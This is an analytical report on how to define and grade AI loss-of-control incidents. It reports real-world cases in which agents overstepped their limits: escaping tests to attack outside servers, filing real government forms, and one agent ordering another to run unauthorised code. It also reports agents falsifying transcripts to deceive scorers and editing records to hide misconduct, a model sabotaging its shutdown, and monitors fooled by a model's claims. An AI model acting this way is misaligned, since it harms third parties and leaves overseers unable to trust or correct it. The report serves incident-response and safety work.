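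In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed events that it labelled "unintended actions". They included the 20 visa applications that its model filed on the State Department's real website, which Hoefer notes Anthropic itself reported to the government. In another case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). In both cases the models used public web forms as any visitor could, without breaking in, so a security team watching for intruders would not have noticed them.

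### Did anyone instruct it?

An investigator can start by checking whether anyone instructed the agent to do what it did. NIST, NSA and CISA count an injected prompt or a planted backdoor as an instruction, and this rule separates misuse from overstepping. If an agent obeyed a planted instruction, the incident is misuse, and the remedy is to keep out whoever planted it.

Under the rule, the same event can be a security breach for one organisation and a control incident for another. One of the agents in AISI's tests left malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up. If another company's system had followed them, its actions would have counted as instructed, so that company would have had a security breach. AISI would have had a control incident, because its agent wrote the instructions on its own.

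Agents can also give one another orders. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, until another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Another agent is not the operator, and it isn't obviously an adversary either. Actions taken on its orders should count as uninstructed. Otherwise, a group of agents could make any breach count as instructed by having one agent order another to commit it.

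Incidents are harder to classify when the instructions were broad. The agents in the hacking exercises were all told to hack something, but none of Anthropic's prompts listed the systems in scope. Whether an order to find a flag covers a company whose name matches the target's is open to interpretation, and the operator who wrote the vague order has a stake in the answer.

### Did the agent have reason to know the limit?

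This question is easy to answer for the Hugging Face incident because the agents wrote down their reasoning. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that noted "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then saw that other agents were doing it and decided to continue.

Claude Mythos 5 is the difficult case because it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To check what the model could have inferred, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably real. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this in about 1% of its steps.

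Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Whatever the model believed therefore had little effect on what it did.

That is a good reason to apply this test the way a court applies negligence, by asking what a careful person would have concluded from the evidence the agent had. Investigators can answer that from the logs, but they may never establish what a model believed. By this standard, Mythos 5 had ample reason to know. Opus 4.7 did too, though less clearly, because it had found a company with the right name on a network it thought belonged to the exercise. When Anthropic replayed that incident with added hints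 that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

However, the test doesn't separate overstepping from malfunction. Replit's agent had an explicit instruction to change nothing, a clearer limit than any that Anthropic's models had, so its supposedly ordinary malfunction is the clearest breach under this test.

### Did it hide what it did?

Concealment seems to be the best evidence that something is more than a fault, because a bug doesn't involve any attempt to hide it. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, which is hard to describe as an ordinary error.

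The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of commands. Those were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the developer uses the scorer to find out what its models can do, so an agent that deceives the scorer also misleads the developer, whether or not it considers the developer.

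Arnold and Llerena, writing in July before these details came out, offered a milder reading in which the systems simply used every available means of solving the task. They warned that deception is hard to define, particularly if it depends on an agent's intentions. It is harder still to define when an agent stays silent. Axios reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. An employee who kept quiet about a burglary in progress would be in serious trouble, but nobody had told these agents to report anything.

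A finding of no concealment is weak evidence. Mythos 5 reached a stranger's live database without hiding anything, and successful concealment leaves little to find. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated tampering. There was also a hint of missed concealment with Mythos 5. When Anthropic asked it during replays whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when the question came with a promise that its operators would not read the answer.

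### Did it carry on after correction?

In most of these cases nobody was watching closely enough to correct the agent, so the best evidence on whether correction would have worked comes from replays. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's runs from points shortly before it did something harmful, and inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next step, 55% with one step in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without the message it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

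The result gives no yes-or-no answer, because the same model obeys a correction or ignores it depending on how long ago the correction arrived. An engineer who tells an agent to stop and sees it stop can't conclude that it will still obey that instruction later.

Persistence alone doesn't rule out a bug either, since a faulty script will repeat the same mistake all night. Such a script won't, however, look for another way to the same end after an engineer blocks the first. After OpenAI's repair in early July, new runs found new routes to the internet within about a day. These were different agents, so none of them had defied a correction, but the model behind them had been in training while earlier agents were using the message board. The test of whether a system looks for another way works better if investigators apply it to the model as well as to each agent.

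### Could people stop it at once?

AISI could stop the activity within an hour of the alert. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July. It then found one more little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents resisted. The company took ten days because it had to find everything that was running.

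The speed of a shutdown depends heavily on how well an organisation keeps track of its own systems, and it is weak evidence of the cause. A simple program that copies itself can be very hard to stop, while a badly misaligned agent may shut down on a single command. Arnold and Llerena list the effort needed to regain control among the facts that would give "loss of control" a usable meaning, and it is essential for judging how serious an event is. But being able to stop a system easily helps little if nobody detects the problem. Anthropic could presumably have ended any of its runs at any time, yet they lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the one that reached PyPI ended when its session timed out.

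### Misconfigured tests or a failure of control

Many of these events can be explained by badly built tests. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if its partner's exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The developers had also removed safeguards that their products include. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied.

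Some of the exercises were also impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. AISI found that faulty prompts had led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. A company that gives a persistent agent an impossible task and leaves it a way to break the rules should perhaps not be surprised when the agent breaks them.

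The behavior of agents at AISI and OpenAI is evidence of a failure of control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own tests had connected Claude to the internet by accident, while AISI had done so on purpose. The same model went after outsiders in both cases. Some of AISI's agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty prompts can't fully explain what happened. OpenAI's agents got past controls that the company had built to keep them in.

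Anthropic's later tests also support this reading. In an exercise with no solution inside the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was just as badly designed for all three, so the difference must come from the models. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

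Better isolation is still the quickest fix, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst of them.

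The misconfigurations gave the agents the opportunity, but they took it because of how the models behaved. The visa forms are a smaller example of both causes. The practice page's failure to load was a plain malfunction, and most software would have stopped there with an error message. Anthropic's model instead found the real page. That is a failure of control in the agencies' limited sense, but it falls far short of the loss of control described in the international reports. So does the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI was able to shut its agents down once it decided to.

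### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers have long dealt with accidents that are not caused by a single broken part. One of their methods, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as keeping a system within set bounds, called safety constraints. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, monitors the system through sensors, decides what to do based on its own picture of the situation, and acts on the system through actuators. An accident happens when this loop fails to keep the system within its bounds, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

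The payroll company might have one agent that deletes old files to save space and another that keeps the backup identical to the original. If the first deletes last year's records, the second deletes the backup copies, and the records are lost. Neither agent has a bug or has broken a rule. An investigator looking for a faulty component would find none, because the fault lies in how the two agents interact and in the fact that no one was watching both.

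*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025, applies this approach to AI using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that goes with STAMP. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could arise.

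The paper's main product is a set of prompts for that last step. The prompts cover the elements of the loop, which are the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the controlled process, the actuators, the sensors and the delays between them. For each element, the paper links the ways in which control can fail to particular characteristics of AI. It considers AI systems both as the controller and as the thing under control. It also describes how small degradations can add up to a loss of control, and it applies the method to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

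OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows the value of analysing the whole control loop. The sensor worked, since the monitoring tool raised an alert and the responders found the message board. The actuator was available, because they could have stopped the run. The decision failed, and so, a week later, did the leaders' understanding of the situation. Looking for the broken part leads to the software flaws, which is roughly where OpenAI's repairs of early July ended. Investigators examining the whole loop would also have asked why a correct alert changed nothing.

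STAMP blurs the line between malfunction and loss of control because it counts any departure from the safety constraints as a loss of control, whatever the cause. Replit's wiped database and the break-in at Hugging Face qualify equally. This helps an engineer decide what to repair, but not a manager who must decide which of the two justifies alerting a minister. The paper also sets alignment aside, so its approach cannot distinguish an agent that misread its limits from one that ignored them. It works through only a simple arrangement in normal operation and leaves systems of many interacting agents to later research, although the Hugging Face break-in was carried out by about 700 agents that nobody had meant to connect.

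## Scales that grade loss of control by severity

A manager deciding whether to alert a minister needs a way to rank events by severity, and knowing their causes doesn't provide one. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several scales that share words such as "severe" and "catastrophic" but measure different things. Some grade the damage from a disaster, while others grade warning signs, the response an event would justify, or the harm people have suffered so far.

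The scales differ most clearly when control has been lost but nobody has been hurt. Take the agent that copied itself to a cloud provider at 2 a.m., but suppose this time that the provider is abroad and does not answer. A month later the copy is still running, nobody can stop it, and as far as anyone can tell it has done nothing. This copy rates close to zero on some scales and fairly high on others.

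### Damage in dollars

Stix and colleagues sort events into three degrees. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. A "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and their example is human extinction.

These categories are based on scenarios that researchers have described, collected in a review of 130 works. Each scenario is a passage that explains in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of the scenarios fitted at least one of the definitions in four policy documents, and only 12 described the outcome precisely enough to estimate its cost.

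The scale has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to stop the harmful process it has already set off. It does not include how hard the damage is to repair afterwards.

Stix and colleagues measure both axes by economic cost. Their argument is that an event costs more if it hurts more people, and also if it lasts longer, as studies of blackouts and recessions suggest. For half of the scenarios they found a published estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other half they made rough calculations of their own. They then converted each cost into a score:

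score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold rise in cost adds just under 7 points. A $1 million accident therefore scores 41, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identified the events that most threaten the country. A flood, an earthquake or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted as a national-level event if it caused direct losses above $100 million. The threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues used the higher threshold, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62.

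The lower figure, adjusted in the same way, would have put the line at about 55, which would make a $500 million event a Bounded loss of control instead of a Deviation. An out-of-control AI system could well damage physical infrastructure, so the lower figure is at least as justified.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded. They include engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports operate very slowly until people take the systems offline. The other four scenarios, all of which end in human extinction, are Strict.

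Because no scenario falls below the line, Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control", as researchers use the term, does not cover anything that has happened so far, and they reserve it for the upper two degrees. Replit's wiped database is therefore a Deviation, and so is the purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without permission after its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues also conclude that the EU code, despite its broad wording, was probably not meant to cover such cases.

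The inference is weaker than it looks because people who write scenarios about AI disasters mostly choose large ones. The sample shows how researchers use a phrase, but it is little evidence of when officials should start to worry. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some contained Deviations may be early signs of something worse.

They also acknowledge that none of the boundaries is exact and that the upper one is only illustrative, because they found no published figure for an existential catastrophe. They add that extinction may be over-represented because it is unusually easy to price. They accept that cost may be an imperfect measure and suggest that later researchers try health or wellbeing instead.

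The most serious limit is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely describe persistence in any detail. Every point therefore has equal coordinates, and the graph contains only one dimension of information. The stray copy would be low on severity and high on persistence, where the graph has no data. None of the three descriptions fits the copy, because it is too hard to contain to be a Deviation and too harmless to be a Bounded loss of control.

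### Warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate threats. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would, in theory, signal a coming loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

Their seven indicators include scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply, and deception, which means producing false beliefs in people. Manipulation includes singling out vulnerable users. Self-preserving behaviour covers attempts to avoid shutdown or correction, and unauthorised resource acquisition covers seeking access, data or human help beyond what the system is allowed. Drift is the gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

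The remaining indicator, goal misgeneralisation, is easiest to see in a computer game. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right end, because it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins.

The number of indications, and where they turn up, set the warning level. There are five levels above a baseline.

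| Level | Name and colour | What puts the situation at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline, white | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Low, green | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | High, orange | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more indicators in one system, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
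| 4 | Severe, red | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems able to act outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency, black | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale, or a system that has pursued misaligned goals on its own with cascading effects |

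Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the UK's terrorism threat levels, which can be "severe" on a day without an attack, as one model for their own. The lower levels of their scale likewise describe how worried people should be, and harm becomes a criterion only at Level 4. A controlled experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, would count as an indication even though it hurt nobody.

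The stray copy has avoided shutdown and taken computing power that nobody gave it. These are two indicators in one system, which is enough for Level 3 on this scale. An official using the scale would have grounds to act before any harm occurred.

However, some of the indicators are so broad that the world may already be past the lower levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study of more than 7,700 AI-generated files that found security flaws in about 12%. If flawed code counts as an indicator, similar incidents are occurring wherever programmers use AI, and the world has been at Level 3 for some time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators have already appeared, in real use as well as in experiments, which on a plain reading rules out Levels 0 and 1.

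Sorting incidents by location also makes some of them hard to grade. If an agent escapes a test and gets into a third party's server, the incident began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it affected a real system, which suggests at least Level 2. The top of the scale may also come too late to serve as a warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI may act faster than people can respond.

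### Classes of response

Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they would justify. The taxonomy starts from the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery, and its classes cover only incidents where recovery is extremely costly. Each class has two sets of measures, one for a system that works against its containment and one for accidents.

| Class | Disruption the incident justifies | Against an adversarial system | For an accident |
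|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Substantial limits on data centres, networks or robots | Cutting or dividing networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
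| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting cross-border links |

Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above the Class 0 boundary. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre probably involves many copies or many cooperating agents, so the required response would jump from one site to many.

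This scale is circular. Officials consult a scale to decide how drastic their response should be, but this one classes an incident by how drastic a response it merits. Gruetzemacher gives no figures for the boundaries between classes and describes them as grey.

Two grids that accompany the classes give more help. The grid for adversarial systems plots how capable a system is against how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A weak system that resists shutdown but has not spread is a "nuisance rogue". A capable system that has just escaped and has nowhere else to operate yet is in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when it is dangerous but still briefly vulnerable. The grid for accidents replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly the systems are linked.

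The stray copy could belong in either of the categories just described. If it runs on a modest model, it is a nuisance, and the operator can keep pressing the cloud provider to delete it. If the model is very capable, the best chance to stop it may have passed during the month of waiting. The harm so far is the same in both cases, so an official could not use a scale of harm to tell which one this is.

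Gruetzemacher also defines a category below the scale, "sub-LOC", for degraded oversight with a straightforward way back to full control. Gruetzemacher says incidents in every class can be extremely costly to recover from, but Class 0 also includes events that developers can trivially stop without outside help, which seem to belong in sub-LOC.

Higher classes require stronger evidence. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, but concedes that officials may not be able to reach such confidence quickly. They could therefore respond to a Class 2 incident with Class 1 measures in its early days.

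### General scales of harm

Older scales cover every kind of AI incident, from biased hiring software to fatal car crashes. The OECD grades hazards and incidents by severity. A hazard can be serious, and an incident can be serious or, at the highest level, a disaster.

Under the OECD's terms, an escaped copy of a model that has harmed no one is a hazard, and it is a serious hazard if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. A grader could imagine such an outcome for almost any escaped copy of a capable model. The terms therefore provide only two grades for a loss of control without victims, and the choice between them depends on a forecast.

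The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses finer grades, rating each incident in 13 categories of harm on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic, according to its *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten of the categories build on a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the project added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. The tracker is meant to make incident data more useful to policymakers. According to its *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 reported incidents.

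A language model assigns the ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the method as a proof of concept. The model reads the reports that people have submitted to the public AI Incident Database and grades the harm they describe. According to the project, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That level of agreement is respectable, but the ratings can't be more accurate than the reports. The decisive evidence of a loss of control is usually in the developer's logs, which members of the public who submit news stories haven't seen.

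On the MIT AI Incident Tracker's scale, the stray copy is Negligible in all 13 categories, because that level covers incidents with no reported harm of a given type. A system nobody can stop gets the same rating as a harmless glitch if it has caused no reported harm. The scale's makers designed it to measure harm, so using it to decide whether to declare a loss of control would be a mistake.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they applied the MIT levels to ten cases while testing criteria for international escalation. In one case, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The resulting harm rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, although an attacker could have used the same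 access to cause harm at level 4 or 5.

A harm scale can include such cases. An older scale in the AI Incident Database counts harm that "nearly occurred" as well as harm that did, so an event in which a few people were almost killed can rate as Severe. This helps with a plane that narrowly misses a building, because the near-harm is obvious. It is much less clear what harm the stray copy nearly caused.

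A forecast might suit the stray copy better than a single rating. MIT FutureTech gave experts 100 points to divide among five levels of harm, from Negligible to Catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030. An incident team could do the same for a live event. If it put 90 points on Negligible and 2 on Catastrophic, the numbers would be rough guesses, but they would include the small chance of catastrophe, which is the most important fact about the stray copy and which a single rating of Negligible leaves out.

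### Severity scores in the US guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set up severity scoring for both control incidents and near-misses. The scale therefore can't count only harm already done, because every near-miss would get the lowest score.

The agencies suggest two factors, the agent's actions and their effect on systems, only as examples. They leave the scoring method to future work and don't explain how to score either factor or combine the two. They also don't mention recoverability as a factor, although they separately recommend building ways to stop an agent rapidly.

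Some of the guidance's practices depend on severity, so a developer without a severity scale cannot be sure which of them to follow. When NIST announced the report of its workshop on incident management in November 2026, its list of next tasks included updating its guidelines for cyber incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what, but it did not include severity scores.

The gap extends beyond the United States and beyond agents. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) had already noted that AI incident databases share no standard method for assessing severity.

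### Combining the axes

| Scale | What it grades | Harm | Persistence or recoverability | Spread | Capability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Outcomes of imagined scenarios | Cost in dollars | The same dollar estimate | Part of severity | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Warning signs | From Level 4 | At Level 5 | Across uses and systems | Through the indicators |
| Gruetzemacher | The response an incident justifies | Yes, without figures | The basis of the taxonomy | Through infrastructure | For adversarial systems |
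| OECD | Actual or plausible harm | Yes | No separate axis | No separate axis | No |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Reported harm | In 13 categories | No separate axis | No separate axis | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incidents, with no scale yet | Impact on systems | Not mentioned | Internal or external | Through the agent's actions |

Ratings from 1 to 5 on each axis are ranks, so adding them up doesn't reliably measure an event's overall severity. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but the scale doesn't define it as twice as bad. A total is still tempting because a single number is easy to report and a law could attach a duty to it.

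Suppose one agent disrupts a company's orders at two sites for several days, and reviewers rate it 3 for harm, 3 for persistence and 2 for spread. They rate the stray copy 1, 5 and 1. The totals are 8 and 7, so the disrupted orders rank as worse. If the reviewers instead decide that each level is twice as serious as the one below, they score the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The same ratings then total 10 and 18, and the stray copy ranks as far worse. The published levels give no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

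*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) turns the severity levels of self-driving car incidents into weights and adds them up over time. About 96% of the incidents were Negligible or Minor, and only three reached Substantial, which had a weight of 10. The study concludes that the weighted totals had limited power to discriminate. Records of AI losses of control would probably contain an even larger share of trivial events, so the total would depend heavily on the weight chosen for the few grave ones.

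Averaging has a similar drawback. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used a version of the MIT data that covers 1,498 incidents and ten types of harm, each rated separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They argue that reducing an incident's 30 ratings to a single score would lose information about how the ratings go together. They use a multidimensional version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to show how concentrated each type of harm is. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm had the highest values. This may help a regulator choose which types of harm to look at first, but the index compares types of harm across a whole database, so it can't grade a single event for an incident team.

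The strength of Stix and colleagues' approach is that it measures harm in dollars, which avoids the problem of ranks because a dollar is the same size everywhere on the scale. Their 0-to-100 scores still can't be added, because two $1 billion events score 61 each but together make a $2 billion event, which scores 63. The dollar amounts behind the scores can be added, but only after somebody has put a price on deaths, lost privacy and the inability to switch a machine off. Gomez and colleagues point out that placing such different harms on one scale always involves value judgements and favours harms that are easy to count.

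Using the highest rating instead of the sum prevents one very bad rating from disappearing among several mild ones, but it can understate a case that is serious in several categories and extreme in none. Gomez and colleagues examined the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. By the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators treated it as severe.

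Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility separately from harm. They check, in four steps, whether people can contain the event, restore control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. People cannot contain the stray copy or regain control of it, but neither the technical systems nor society needs repair. These four results describe the event better than any total score, and an incident team can use them to decide where to direct its efforts.

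Separate ratings also make it easier to report what is still unknown. In the first hours of an incident, engineers may know which files an agent touched but not whether they can stop it. If they add up the ratings they have, the unknown ones count as zero, and the event scores lowest when it would be easiest to stop.

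## How cyber incidents are graded

Cybersecurity teams also have to grade events before they have all the facts. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since April 2017, a US federal civilian agency has one hour to report a break-in after its security team identifies it. If the agency doesn't have complete information, it sends its best estimate and updates it later. CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating.

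CISA speeds up the first report by leaving the analysis of causes until the end of the process. An agency that does not yet know how the intruder got in can enter "unknown". Declaring an AI control incident is harder because the definition includes a condition about the cause, that nobody instructed the agent.

### The US severity levels

The US government adopted a common scale for cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, in 2016 under Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The table condenses the schema's wording from CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* and adds what each level triggers.

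| Level | Name | Expected effect | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, national government or lives | Full coordination |
| 4 | Severe | Likely "significant" impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties | Full coordination |
| 3 | High | Likely "demonstrable" impact on any of these or on public confidence | Full coordination |
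| 2 | Medium | Possible impact on any of these | Some coordination, if needed |
| 1 | Low | Impact unlikely | Normally none |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | None |

The scale contains no figures. Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly in using the word "significant" instead of "demonstrable", which is confusing because officials call every incident from Level 3 upwards a "significant cyber incident". Most of the wording describes what is likely to happen, so graders have to forecast. To help them, the plan pairs the levels with what the attacker has visibly done, from "engagement" (trying to get in) through "presence" (being inside) to "effect" (doing damage).

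Level 3 is the most important threshold because any incident at or above it triggers the coordination arrangements in PPD-41, according to a 2016 White House fact sheet. The main one is the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which CISA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies plan a joint response with other affected departments. In practice, officials still have to decide whether to form the group. According to CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, they also consider the incident's size, its complexity and the number of agencies involved, besides its level.

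Under the draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, which coordinates policy from the White House, try to agree on a level, and the National Security Council decides if they can't. The draft describes the scale as a qualitative baseline for these discussions and notes that many sectors have developed their own versions.

Federal agencies must report a "major incident" to Congress within seven days. The affected agency decides whether an incident is major, but CISA will suggest that label for any incident rated Level 3.

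US law also allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to formally declare a significant incident, which releases money from a special response fund. Among other conditions, other resources must be likely to be insufficient. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. The expiry date is sensible because it requires the Secretary to reconsider whether the emergency is still going on.

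### From answers to a score

CISA produces its risk rating with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), which converts answers in eight categories into a score from 0 to 100. The reporting agency supplies the basic facts about damage, recovery and location. CISA's analysts assess the attacker, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and how much the country would suffer if the victim stopped working altogether.

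Each answer has a number of points, and each category has a weight. As OSCE's *Cyber Incident Classification*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, explains, the analyst multiplies the points by the weights and adds up the results. A final step stretches the sum to fit the scale:

score = 100 × (weighted sum − lowest possible sum) ÷ (highest possible sum − lowest possible sum)

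The subtraction ensures that the mildest possible incident scores 0 even if the mildest answers carry some points.

CISA's weights do not seem to be public. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, from the federal response team that became part of CISA, contains only notional values that differ from CISA's, so the weights and points in the following example are invented. Suppose a criminal gang steals an administrator's password at a hospital, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. Each answer earns between 1 and 5 points.

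| Category | What the responders find | Points | Weight | Points × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | A critical service is down | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Observed activity | The attacker is encrypting files | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Location of observed activity | The servers that manage the hospital's network | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Actor characterisation | A known criminal gang | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Information impact | The gang has administrator passwords | 4 | 4 | 16 |
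| Recoverability | Recovery time is unpredictable and needs outside help | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Few other sectors rely on this hospital | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Potential impact | Losing one hospital would have little national effect | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **30** | **116** |

The weights add up to 30, so the sum can range from 30 (1 point everywhere) to 150 (5 points everywhere). The score is 100 × (116 − 30) ÷ (150 − 30), or about 72.

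An hour after the discovery, the responders might only have suspected that the gang had taken data, and might have expected to recover on a predictable schedule with some extra staff. If each of those answers earned 2 points instead of 4, the weighted sum would be 100 and the score 58. The score would then rise to 72 over the next two days because the hospital had learned more, even though the attack had not become worse.

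The weights have a similar effect. If the government cared more about national consequences and gave the last two categories a weight of 6 instead of 2, the final score would fall from 72 to 62. NCISS also adds up ranks, so its totals have the same weakness as totals on the AI scales. US-CERT warns users of the demo that a blank category counts as 0, which makes the score inaccurate until every category is filled in.

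Still, the categories force responders to ask useful questions, and recoverability deserves particular attention because the US guidance on AI control incidents doesn't mention it as a factor in severity. CISA gives it four levels:

- **Regular:** the organisation can predict the recovery time with the resources it has.
- **Supplemented:** it can predict the recovery time but needs more resources.
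- **Extended:** it cannot predict the recovery time and needs outside help.
- **Not recoverable:** recovery is impossible, for example because someone has published stolen sensitive data.

The last example shows that the category combines whether systems can be restored with whether the harm can be undone. If a hospital restored every computer within hours but its patient records were on the internet, the incident would still be graded "not recoverable". A scale for AI would do better to separate the two, as Gomez and colleagues do.

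NCISS uses the phrase "loss of control" in the name of its highest level of functional impact, alongside "denial of critical services". CISA explains that this level means a critical system has become unavailable, so the level can apply to incidents that don't involve AI.

CISA then converts the score into a colour. It uses seven colours for the six levels of the severity schema because Level 0 has two, blue for minor events and white for negligible ones.

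### Britain's two scales

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, grades incidents in six categories. Category 1 is the worst, whereas the American levels rise with severity. The NCSC bases the categories largely on who the victim is and specifies who should lead the response to each.

| Category | Name | Typical case | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|---|
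| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating |
| 2 | Highly significant incident | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | Usually the NCSC |
| 3 | Significant incident | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government | Usually the NCSC |
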